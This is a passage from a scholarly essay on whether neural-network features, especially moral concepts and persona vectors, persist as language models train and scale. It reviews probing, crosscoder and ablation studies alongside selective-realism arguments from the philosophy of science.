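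A low similarity score also does not show that a concept has gone. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress and reconstruct data. Without any constraint on the weights, none of 500 pairs reached a CKA score of 0.99, even with unlimited data. Yet the two networks in each pair preserved the same information. One network can double the length of a direction without changing the output if its next layer halves it. Successful transfers of individual directions between language models are therefore compatible with low overall similarity.

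The mathematics behind natural abstractions applies to single concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, and ask when one agent's variable must be recoverable from the other's. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any chunk of the gas, and once we know it, measuring one chunk doesn't help us predict a distant one. Any other variable that fully explains the connection between the chunks must then contain enough information to work out the temperature, because that variable accounts for everything the chunks have in common. The result still holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met.

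A moral concept might meet the first condition in some cases. If two witnesses' accounts each reveal that an act was cruel, a model that fully explains why the accounts agree must contain enough information to determine that it was cruel. In other cases, one account might describe an injury and only the other mention that it happened during surgery, so neither alone would settle whether the act was cruel. The theorem cannot establish which case is typical. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this research, therefore separates the claim that different systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematical account of what those abstractions are.

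The theorem also requires the two models to make the same predictions about the observations in question, so it does not cover cases where the later model predicts them better. Even where it applies, it guarantees only that the concept can be recovered from the later model, not that the model uses it.

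## Moral concepts from word vectors to current language models

Researchers have looked for moral concepts in language models since at least 2019, when the models were much weaker than today's. Their results give a short record of what happened to these concepts as models improved. Nearly all the studies used methods that start from human moral categories, which limits what the record can show about whether models replaced old concepts with new ones.

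### One direction for right and wrong

The oldest models in this record are word vectors, which represent each word by a single list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses therefore get similar vectors, but "kill" has the same vector in "kill time" and "kill people". Sentence encoders came later. They are neural networks that produce one vector for a whole sentence, so they can take context into account.

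Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, describe how Jentzsch and colleagues used a sentence encoder to score actions. They put an action into a question, such as "Should I kill people?", and compared its vector q with the vectors a and b for the answers "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not":

score = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

A positive score means the question is closer to "yes". Jentzsch and colleagues averaged the scores from ten differently worded questions. Using the Universal Sentence Encoder, they found that killing living beings scored as wrong and killing time as fine.

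Schramowski and colleagues repeated this with Sentence-BERT, a newer encoder. They compared both encoders' scores for single verbs with scores from word vectors, which are higher for verbs that lie closer to positive words than to negative ones. The correlation was 0.73 for the older encoder and 0.88 for the newer one, so three successive kinds of model gave largely similar scores for which actions are good and bad. However, the test used only the most positive and most negative verbs in the word vectors, which makes a high correlation easier to get and leaves harder cases largely untested.

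The best-known result came two years later, when Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a single "moral direction". They chose good, neutral and bad actions, such as helping, lying and stealing, put each into several questions and averaged the resulting vectors. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If this direction is m, the moral score of any phrase with vector u is

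score = u·m

In BERT, m accounted for 25.6% of the variation between actions. In the Universal Sentence Encoder, the top two directions accounted for 12.1% and 7.9%, and neither stood out as the moral one. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that better language models have better moral directions.

This early comparison between generations counts slightly against the pessimist, because the same distinction was more prominent in the newer model. But the two encoders differ in architecture and training, and even in BERT three quarters of the variation lay in other directions.

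### What the single direction missed

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, applied the method to models of English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. The scores usually correlated with people's ratings at around 0.8 on the original list of phrases, but on lines from film subtitles they often depended on individual words. An English model gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because "like you" sounds friendly. A multilingual model gave the German for "pure poison" a positive score, perhaps because the German word for poison is "Gift". The models also had trouble with negation. Hämmerl and colleagues call a single axis a simplistic model of morality.

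They also found that whether one detects the direction depends on the method. When they averaged the multilingual model's vectors for the separate words of an English phrase, the moral scores correlated at −0.30 with people's ratings. After they trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.86. This training involved no moral labels, so it probably made existing information easier to extract. Someone who tested an old model in the first way and a new one in the second might wrongly conclude that the concept emerged as models improved.

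A related study, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024), shows how a concept can seem to fade. The researchers used pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness, such as eating a sour apple and eating a laundry pod. Using only the direction of greatest variation in one of OpenAI's embedding models, they identified the more pleasant scenario 73.9% of the time. BERT-large had reached 74.6% after training on the whole dataset.

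Freire and colleagues then compared models of different sizes in four families. Accuracy never fell as models grew when they used the top 300 directions, but it sometimes did when they used only the top one, as in the DeBERTa family. Apparently, a larger model can keep information about wellbeing even if that information no longer lies along its main direction of variation. Someone who tracked only that direction could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the information. The study compares accuracy and does not test whether any direction in one model corresponds to a direction in another.

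### Several moral directions

Recent studies mostly look for several moral concepts at once, and many take their categories from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory on which people's moral judgements draw on a handful of innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. In this theory, care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. Critics dispute that these concerns are innate and that they are the right ones, and a rival theory explains moral judgement mostly by perceived harm. The categories can still be useful for testing a model even if the theory is wrong about people.

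In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. For each of five moral foundations, the researchers collected about 200 short scenarios in which someone violates it. They computed a direction for each foundation by taking the model's average activation for these scenarios and subtracting its average for other scenarios, including some that merely breach a convention. They then checked whether the direction could pick out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundation.

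The directions separated the labelled posts from the comparison posts to some degree for all five foundations in all seven base models. These models therefore had moral directions before anyone trained them as assistants. But the gap between the two groups was only 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so they overlapped heavily. Yu and colleagues reported the layer with the largest gap for each foundation, which makes the separation look somewhat stronger than it is at a typical layer.

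Further training had no consistent effect on these gaps. The gap for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and the gap for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, while all five gaps shrank in Qwen2.5-7B, by between 0.09 and 0.34. The gaps in Llama-3.1-70B changed little. Yu and colleagues measured the change at the layer that had been best in the base model, so a concept that moved to another layer would look weaker than it was.

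They also added each direction to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, the answers shifted towards the target foundation roughly in proportion to the strength of the intervention. This is better evidence that the models can use these directions than just being able to read them from the activations, though the questionnaire and the directions come from the same theory.

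In one Llama model, the sparse autoencoder features closest to the care direction included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. Adding the ten closest features shifted the model's answers more than adding the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases. "Care" may therefore be a convenient name for a group of narrower features. A later model could have different features in this group and still have a direction that researchers would label "care".

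Schramowski and colleagues looked for one moral axis in older models, while Yu and colleagues looked for five in newer ones, so their results don't show that the number of moral concepts has grown. Establishing that would require running the same test on both generations.

### When moral concepts form

The best evidence about how moral concepts change comes from checkpoints of a single model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, covering its first 36,000 training steps. In one set of sentence pairs, the two sentences differed in a single morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In another, the moral difference depended on context. For example, lying to one's parents to protect a brother is morally different from lying to them to humiliate him, although neither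 "protect" nor "humiliate" alone determines whether an action is right.

The table shows when the probes' average accuracy across layers first reached 70%. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier whose only input was which words each sentence contained.

| Distinction | Reached 70% at step | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
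| Positive and negative descriptions | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Correct and incorrect grammar | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The rows are in the same order in the second and last columns, so the probes may have learned the first distinction sooner only because the words themselves revealed it. To show that the model combines words into a moral meaning, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types of context-dependent pair and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the distinguishing words. In the finished model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for the words-only classifier. The probe's accuracy on this test started near chance, reached 78% by step 5,000 and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000.

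Probes could still detect the simpler distinction after the more complex one appeared, so the network seems to have added the second without discarding the first. But Bayazit and colleagues found that a network can come to rely less on particular words as it develops grammatical categories. A network could similarly come to rely less on morally loaded words, and a probe would not detect that change.

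High accuracy can also hide changes in how firmly a model represents a distinction. Probes for morally loaded words hardly improved after step 4,000, so Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much it took to make the probes fail. The amount fell by about three quarters between steps 4,000 and 36,000, mostly because the activations had changed in size. After a correction for size, the amount stayed roughly level, so this measure also suggests stability.

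### How the directions are arranged

In a follow-up study, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six foundations and examined the angles between the resulting directions. The directions would be nearly identical, with cosines close to 1, if the model represented only whether a sentence was about morality, while unrelated concepts would have cosines close to 0.

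In the middle of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties, including tense, topic and sentiment. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common, which might be a concept of morality or the emotional charge that moral sentences tend to carry. Reblitz-Richardson did not run a control with sentences that are emotional but not moral, which would separate these two explanations.

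Averages at different layers of OLMo-2 7B ranged from 0.19 to 0.24, so the larger model's directions were arranged similarly overall. This is only indirect evidence that it kept the smaller model's concepts, because two models can have the same average angle between directions even if their directions for care respond to different things.

Across the 1B checkpoints, the average cosine was 0.06 at step 0, 0.18 at step 1,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model seems to have formed a shared moral component first and then distinguished the foundations a little more. Later training refined this early arrangement, with no sign that the model discarded it. But these checkpoints cover only 76 billion tokens, about 3% of what the finished model was trained on. The finished model's average of 0.26 suggests that the decline continued or levelled off, though the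 arrangement could have changed in between.

The arrangement does not appear to follow the theory. If it did, care, fairness and liberty would be closer to one another than to loyalty, authority and sanctity. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would have had a 10% chance of occurring at random, and the test could not have reached the usual 5% threshold. But at every layer of the 1B model, at least three other splits fitted better than the theory's. The most common pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

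Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, in which two foundations conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more pain. The directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for about 12% of the direction for a dilemma, compared with 4% for two unrelated foundations. In the 7B model, the figures were 9% and 3%. Much of the remainder probably reflects the difference between short statements and small stories, so the remainder is weak evidence of a separate concept of moral conflict.

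### What further training changes

A third study followed moral directions from the start of training to the finished assistant. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared moral and neutral texts from three datasets to find three moral directions in OLMo-3 7B. Together they define a three-dimensional moral subspace of the model's activation space. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. At step 1,000, the subspace's cosine with its version at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and by the end of that stage it had risen to 0.999.

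The next stage, training on example conversations, lowered it to 0.757, a turn of about 40 degrees. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, left it there. Probes could decode moral content perfectly throughout.

Reblitz-Richardson calls this turn a single rigid rotation, but the same cosine could result from a turn shared by the whole network or from a real rearrangement. Either way, after a 40-degree turn, a monitoring tool that still used the original direction would pick up only about three quarters of the signal.

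In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied the same model but looked for the character traits of evil, sycophancy (agreeing with a user whether or not the user is right), impoliteness and humor. They described a character with the trait, had the model continue the text, and kept only coherent continuations that expressed the trait. They did the same for a character with the opposite trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of continuations.

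Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vectors, but adding them to the finished assistant's activations still made it express the trait more. An early vector can apparently point in a substantially different direction from the final one and still overlap with it enough to strengthen the trait.

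The content of some traits also shifted. In the texts the model produced for the evil character, cruelty for pleasure became more common early in training. In the sycophantic texts, avoiding direct criticism became less common. The evil vectors of an early and a late checkpoint therefore don't represent exactly the same thing, so the concept was partly kept and partly rebuilt.

The persona vectors started far from their final directions, while the moral subspace of the same model started close to where it ended. One likely reason is that the moral subspace comes from fixed passages that the model reads, whereas the persona vectors come from passages that it writes, which change as it learns to write better.

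A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results, with one exception that favours the pessimist. Evil vectors taken from the model before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, while the early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly still worked. Later evil vectors did have an effect, so the assistant had not lost the trait entirely. The model may have rebuilt its representation of evil late in pretraining, or the training that followed pretraining may have suppressed only the part that the early vectors capture.

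### Why labelled probes favour persistence

Apart from that exception, moral concepts look stable, but the methods would often make them look stable even if they were not. A probe for care will succeed in any model whose activations still reveal whether a sentence is about care. A good language model can hardly lose this information, because people often write about care and the topic affects which words come next.

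A model could therefore reorganise its moral concepts thoroughly and still pass the test. Similarly, one could use modern tables of planetary positions to work out roughly where Ptolemy would have put a planet's equant, although astronomers no longer use equants.

Reblitz-Richardson's probes for the six non-moral properties also reached perfect accuracy at their best layers, so a readable category need not be an important one. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped OLMo-2 7B's activations for moral sentences without labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations, with a best score of 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The foundations can be read from the model's activations, but the activations for moral sentences are not mainly organized by them.

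Probes can find only what someone has labelled, so these studies would also miss the alien concepts that Olah expected in very capable models and the loss of any moral feature that nobody had thought of.

The objection is weaker against two of the findings. Labels determine which directions a researcher looks for, but not the angles between those directions, so the similar angles in the 1B and 7B models are some evidence of structure that the researcher did not impose. Labels also do not guarantee that adding a direction will change a model's behaviour, as it did in the experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Moskvoretskii and colleagues.

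Probes can also respond to the format of the test. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on questions about duties, consequences, virtue, justice and common sense in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Probes for duties worked fairly well on virtue, while probes for common sense did little better than guessing on justice. Further checks showed that the probes relied partly on surface features of the question templates, so some may have failed on new topics just because the questions had a different form. This weakens the evidence that the models have several moral concepts instead of one general sense of good and bad. In a similar experiment, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) disregarded 23 layers of a Qwen model because the probes there had not learned properly.

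Finally, the labels record what certain people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticised *Delphi*, a model trained to give moral judgements, on this point. As *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) summarises the objection, an average of moral judgements often reflects the majority view or the status quo, and this does not make it correct.

### Small datasets written by other models

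Each of Reblitz-Richardson's foundation probes was trained on only 32 pairs of sentences, drawn from a pool written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to expand their scenarios, though people checked the results. Using recent models this way could also bias the results towards finding that concepts persist, because a recent model's examples of unfairness will tend to fit the concept as recent models represent it. A probe trained on those examples tests whether the current concept can be detected in older checkpoints, and may miss whatever was distinctive about the older concept.

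Reblitz-Richardson checked the results with 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. For each foundation, the direction from these scenarios had a cosine between 0.07 and 0.21 with the direction from the original sentences. That is well above chance, since two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

But it is low compared with the average cosine between different foundations within the original dataset, which was 0.41 at one layer when the directions were calculated the same way. The choice of examples therefore seems to have affected the directions more than the foundation did. The overlap between the datasets might even come entirely from the component that all the moral directions share. Part of the discrepancy is surely noise, since the psychologists' set had only five scenarios per foundation. But if two sets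 of examples give such different directions for care in the same model, a similar difference between two models would not show that the concept had changed.

### The missing comparison between generations

The studies of training cover models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of the 2026 studies has 72 billion. The checkpoints in the training studies also inherit weights from earlier checkpoints, which makes it easier for concepts to persist. The closest thing to a comparison between generations of models is still the comparison of the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERT, both of which are far weaker than current models.

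No published study appears to have compared moral features across successive generations of frontier models. One obstacle is that the developers of most frontier models do not let outsiders examine the activations. Open models avoid this problem. Yu and colleagues tested both Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3, but they measured how well each model separated the foundations, not whether the directions in one correspond to those in the other.

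A more informative study could start with the older model and no moral labels. Researchers would find the model's features with a sparse autoencoder, identify those that affect its answers to moral questions, and only then describe what those features respond to. Next, they could look for each feature's counterpart in the newer model and, as a baseline, in a second copy of the older model trained from a different seed. If far more moral features lacked a counterpart in the newer model than in the copy, that would be the first direct evidence of turnover in moral concepts.

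## What the cases share, and whether the discarded features did the work

The main cases differ in what changed, how much better the successor was and how good the evidence is.

| Case | Axis | Verdict | Successor's advantage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers in modular addition | training time | dropped | from failing on new sums to nearly 100% | strong, but from a tiny network |
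| Detectors for words and endings in Pythia-1B | training time | mostly rebuilt | almost none on agreement | few features, one type of crosscoder |
| Emergent features in Pythia-160M | training time | mostly kept | large | shows presence, not use |
| Chess concepts in AlphaZero | training time | basic ones kept, broader ones perhaps rebuilt | very large | good for what probes can read, weaker for use |
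| Shortcuts for comparing countries in OLMo-2 | size | method replaced, features unknown | 61% to 85% | good for answers, none from inside the network |
| Truth directions in LLaMA-2 | size | added or rebuilt | not measured | mixed |
| Indirect-object algorithm in Pythia | size and training time | kept, in different heads | small | good within one family |
| The same task in Pythia and OLMo models | model family | partly rebuilt | no clear successor | one study |
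| Texture in image classifiers | generation | kept, with less influence | varies by test | good, but the starting point is disputed |
| Edge and curve detectors | generation | kept | large | many observations, few controlled tests |
| Moral directions | mostly training time | mostly kept | large | weak, because the methods favour persistence |

### Which features last

Surface cues lose influence more often than abstract features do. Pythia-1B came to rely less on word endings and more on grammatical categories, and the larger OLMo-2 models shifted from using the order of the names to using the countries' areas. In some newer image models, texture counts for less when it conflicts with shape. But the networks mostly seem to have kept these cues, and the main change was that the cues affected their answers less. Probes can still detect word frequency late in Pythia's training, and the more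 accurate image models tend to be more sensitive to texture.

There are exceptions in both directions. Edges are among the most superficial visual features, yet they last longest, while Pythia-1B almost stopped using its grammatical detector for regular plurals. Bayazit and colleagues list seven important features as specific to OLMo-1B's last checkpoint. Three of them detect line breaks, and two of those three had no measurable effect earlier. How widely useful a feature is may therefore predict its survival better than how abstract it is, since edges and line breaks both appear almost everywhere.

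Algorithms also tend to outlast the components that run them. Pythia models of different sizes identify indirect objects in much the same steps, even though individual heads gain and lose roles during training. Networks that do modular addition can use different frequencies for the same procedure. The larger OLMo-2 models are an exception, because their method of comparing countries changed. Models from different families can also rely on different types of head for the indirect-object task.

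In the clearest cases of replacement, networks stopped relying on memorised sums or choosing countries by position, but those earlier methods had not worked very well. The pessimist needs a predecessor that used different features and was equally successful, and only Pythia-1B's features for grammatical agreement come close to providing one.

### Selective realism

A long list of discarded features helps the pessimist only if those features contributed to the earlier models' success. Selective realists say the same about discarded parts of scientific theories. Philip Kitcher distinguished a theory's working posits, which figure in its solutions to problems, from things the theory merely seems to presuppose, and he put the ether in the second group. John Worrall instead distinguished a theory's structure from its content. Fresnel's equations for light survived when physicists gave up the ether,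 so Worrall would have us trust the equations but not the account of what light waves are made of.

Psillos gives a more exact test in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*. Suppose that a hypothesis H, some other hypotheses H′ and some background assumptions A together imply a successful prediction. H made an indispensable contribution if it meets two conditions:

1. H′ and A do not imply the prediction without H.
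2. No other available hypothesis that is consistent with H′ could replace H.

The replacement must have independent motivation, because anyone could invent a hypothesis just to yield the prediction. Pierre-Simon Laplace, for example, correctly predicted how fast sound travels through air by assuming that the air exchanges no heat with its surroundings as the sound passes. He worked within the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, but Psillos argues that the prediction did not require that assumption.

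Some discarded features, such as Pythia's initialisation features and AlphaZero's imbalance score, seem to fail the first condition, so a selective realist can ignore them. The detectors for word endings are harder to dismiss, because they helped Pythia-1B choose the right verb.

### The hindsight objection

Stanford (2003) objects in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* that realists can identify which parts of old theories made them successful only because they know which parts survived. They can't do this for current theories, whose successors do not exist yet. Realists would need what he calls "prospectively applicable" criteria, which scientists could have used before a theory was replaced to tell which of its parts its success supported.

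Psillos anticipated this objection, having made a similar one against Kitcher. He replied that scientists themselves identify the working parts of their theories. In his view, the leading caloric theorists believed the laws their predictions depended on and were suspicious of the caloric fluid.

Stanford answers with cases in which leading scientists misjudged what their theories needed:

- Maxwell argued that when energy travels between two bodies, it must be somewhere after it leaves the first and before it reaches the second. He concluded that there must be a material medium to hold it.
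- August Weismann, a nineteenth-century biologist, argued that the hereditary material must differ between kinds of cell, because otherwise the cells could not develop differently. Biologists now think that cells with the same hereditary material can do so.
- Antoine Lavoisier wrote that it was difficult to conceive of heat without a material fluid, although Psillos counts him among the cautious caloric theorists.

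These cases support a new pessimistic induction about scientists' ability to tell which parts of a theory are responsible for its success. Stanford's point holds even if scientists are sometimes right. If they are often wrong, we cannot safely rely on their judgement about current theories.

Worrall's version has a further problem, which Stanford illustrates with Francis Galton's law of inheritance. According to Galton, each side of the family contributes 1/4 of a person's inheritance through the parent, 1/8 through the grandparents, 1/16 through the great-grandparents and so on, so that the contributions from both sides add up to 1. The law still predicts some population averages correctly, but modern genetics does not treat these fractions as a basic fact about inheritance. A formula can therefore survive after scientists have abandoned the account behind it. For the same reason, the survival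 of an algorithm is weak evidence when the algorithm is described very abstractly.

### Ablation before a successor exists

Researchers can remove a feature from a neural network and rerun it to see what fails, but nobody could do this with the ether in Maxwell's physics. Votsis notes that it is often hard to see which concepts contribute to a scientific theory, while engineers have automatic methods for finding which input variables contribute to a model. Removing features in this way, called ablation, can similarly show which features inside the network contribute, and it requires no knowledge of later models.

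A good ablation experiment compares the effect of removing the chosen features with the effect of removing others that are active about as often and as strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) did this for tasks that a model must learn from examples in its prompt. On one task, removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched features left it at 93.6% on average. Ge and colleagues found that a few tens of features were enough to disrupt or restore Pythia-160M's performance on three tasks, at checkpoints throughout training.

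Much of what a network represents seems to matter little for a given prediction. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven language models into components and gave each component a weight between 0 and 1. They chose the weights to keep the total small while preserving either the activations or the model's predictions. Reconstructing the activations took 73% of the maximum total weight, while preserving the predictions took only 6.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. So the components that account for most of the variation in a network's activations may not be the ones that matter for its predictions.

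Ablation tests only the first of Psillos's two conditions. It can show that a particular trained network needs a feature, but not that nothing else could do the same job. Maxwell was wrong about the second condition, since he thought only a material medium could carry the energy, and ablation would not have exposed this mistake. Even if one network needs a feature, another may work without it.

Still, the selective realist can now predict that features ablation shows to be important in an earlier model will survive in later models more often than unimportant ones. If they do, ablation at least partly answers Stanford's demand. Otherwise, ablation is no better a guide than Maxwell's or Weismann's judgement, and the pessimist can extend Stanford's new induction to neural networks.

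A feature's apparent importance can depend on the tool that found it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed features that respond to a single token and measured how much less likely the model became to predict that token. On the same model, features from two families of autoencoder mattered, while features from a third seemed redundant, with the token returning to near its original rank at least 96% of the time.

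A feature's importance may also change during training while a probe detects it equally well. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the training loss responds to changes along a concept's directions, compared with directions for randomly assigned labels. In Pythia-1B, this sensitivity peaked early for parts of speech and for categories of noun, then declined, although probes could still detect both concepts. For word frequency, it peaked early and later rose again. Low sensitivity does not prove that a concept is unused, because the network may already be using it well. But a ranking of features by importance may hold for only part of training.

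### Whether the important features survived

The crosscoder results are the closest available test within a training run. Bayazit and colleagues checked their estimates of importance by removing the top ten features one at a time. The estimated and measured changes in a feature's importance between two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 in both Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B.

Most of Pythia-1B's most important features were shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, though many other features were not. The top-ten lists are less favourable to the selective realist. Comparing the two checkpoints directly, Bayazit and colleagues class six features as specific to the earlier one, eight as specific to the later one and only three as shared. By the end of training, two of the six earlier features had lost all their measurable effect, and the other four kept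 between 16% and 37% of theirs.

OLMo-1B seems to have been more stable. Five of the nine features that became important by 33 billion tokens were shared with the final checkpoint at 3 trillion. The OLMo comparison starts later in training, so features may become more stable as training goes on, but two models with so few features are not enough to establish this.

We can't tell from these lists whether importance helps a feature survive, because they include no unimportant features for comparison. Features chosen for their large effect at one checkpoint are also likely to look weaker at another, because some of the large estimates will be partly due to chance. The standard crosscoder penalty can also make survival look rarer than it is.

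*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) does have a comparison group. It studied pruning, which removes some of a trained network's weights to make it smaller. It compared features that had a close match in the pruned model with features that did not, by measuring how much removing a single feature changed the model's predictions. The effect was nearly the same for both groups in all six comparisons, across three families of models.

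This result is only weak evidence against the selective realist's prediction, because pruning damages an existing network, whereas a successor learns to perform better. The study also judged survival by comparing the directions found by different autoencoders. Autoencoders often find different directions even in the same model, so some of the features that seemed to disappear may have survived, which would make the two groups look more alike.

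### An experiment to test the prediction

A proper test would rank the features before anyone looked at the successor. Researchers could start with *PolyPythias* (2025), fifty training runs of Pythia models with different sizes and random seeds. The models acquired linguistic information mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and improved most between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A checkpoint at step 10,000 would therefore be a reasonable predecessor on the tasks it already does well.

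The researchers would train sparse autoencoders on the predecessor alone. A crosscoder would reintroduce hindsight because it learns its dictionary from both models, so the later model would help determine what counts as a feature of the earlier one. Ranking features by their average importance over all checkpoints, as Ge and colleagues did for a different purpose, would have the same problem because it ranks surviving features higher. The researchers would instead measure each feature's importance by ablation in the predecessor, compare it with matched controls, repeat the measurement with a second type of autoencoder and publish the ranking.

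They would then look for each feature's counterpart in two successors: a later checkpoint from the same run, and a larger model trained separately. For the later checkpoint, they could adapt a method from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. It finds the scale β at which a feature best explains a model's activations:

β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d − h(x)‖²

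Here f(x) is the feature's strength on input x, d is its direction and h(x) is the model's activation. If β is close to zero in the later model but not in the earlier one, the feature is probably gone. Because features can rotate during training, the researchers would also have to fit a new direction in the later model. For the larger model, they would first need a map between the two activation spaces. In both cases, a feature would count as a counterpart only if it responded to similar inputs and had a similar effect.

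The analysis could use a regression:

P(survives) = σ(a + b log I + c log F + e S)

I is the feature's importance in the predecessor, F is how often it is active, and S is how reliably autoencoders trained with other seeds find it. As before, σ converts the total into a probability. The selective realist predicts that b is positive. Leaving out S would bias the result in the realist's favour, because features that autoencoders don't find reliably tend to have little effect and to look as if they have disappeared.

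If b were positive between checkpoints but not between separately trained models, inherited weights would be the likely explanation. A positive b in both comparisons would be good evidence that useful features survive, but not that accurate ones do, because a misleading shortcut can be very useful. The researchers should therefore include tasks with a known shortcut, such as comparing countries by how often their names appear, and use ablation to find the features the shortcut depends on. If those features disappeared while equally useful accurate features survived, usefulness alone could not explain the difference.

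## Whether the record supports pessimism about moral concepts

Without such an experiment, a pessimist about moral concepts has to argue from the existing cases. Even if those cases included far more discarded features than they do, the pessimist would still need to show that current features are relevantly similar to the old ones, and that moral features are relevantly similar to the rest. Philosophers of science have raised several objections to the inference from past theories to present ones, and some of these apply more strongly to neural networks than others.

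### Base rates

Suppose a feature that tracks something real has a 90% chance of helping a model with its task, and any other feature has a 10% chance. The table applies these chances to two imaginary models with 1,000 features each.

| | Real features | Real and successful | Not real but successful | Share of successful features that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
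| Later model | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

In the early model, half of the successful features track nothing real. If better models discarded all of those, the record would look bad for the realist, even though success was as good a test in the early model as in the later one. In both, a real feature was nine times as likely to succeed as one that tracks nothing real. The difference is that fewer of the early model's features were real.

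In *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, Lewis (2001) objects that Laudan's list might show only that true theories were once rare. If the base rate of true theories (their share of all theories) used to be low, most successful theories would have been false even if success was a reliable sign of truth.

The same point counts against the optimist. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) explains why with the example of a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 of every 1,000 people tested will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Someone who infers that a model's features are accurate because the model succeeds, without knowing how common accurate features are, makes the same mistake as a patient who takes a positive result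 as near-certain proof of illness.

Magnus and Callender think this leaves the realist with a dilemma. If we can find out independently how many current theories are true, we don't need the no-miracles argument. If we can't, we have to assume that many are true in order to make the argument, which is what it was meant to establish. They recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about all of science with "retail" arguments about particular things, such as the evidence for atoms. A retail argument for a cruelty feature would use tests of that feature, such as checking whether it stays inactive when harmless text contains angry words.

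The 2024 no-miracles argument for AI systems tries to avoid the dilemma by estimating the base rate from how often systems succeed. Suppose 30% of them do, and the chances of success are again 0.9 for accurate systems and 0.1 for inaccurate ones. Then

base rate = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

P(accurate | successful) = (0.9 × 0.25) / 0.3 = 0.75

So three quarters of the successful systems would be accurate, although only a quarter of all systems are. The weakest assumption is that an inaccurate system has only a 0.1 chance of success, because Laudan's examples are meant to show that false theories succeed more often than realists think. If that chance were 25%, the base rate of accurate systems would be about 8%, and the share of successful systems that are accurate would fall from 75% to 23%. The calculation therefore helps only someone who has already settled much of the dispute with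 Laudan.

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, doubts that theories have a base rate. To calculate one, we would have to count the theories that were both false and unsuccessful, and it is unclear whether to include every published proposal or only those by eminent scientists. An autoencoder lists a network's useless features along with its useful ones, which seems to make counting easier, but the list depends on which autoencoder one uses, even for the same network. Training also favours features that help, so a trained network's features are a biased sample of those a network could have. Magnus and Callender describe the same bias in mature sciences, where scientists accept theories partly because they succeed.

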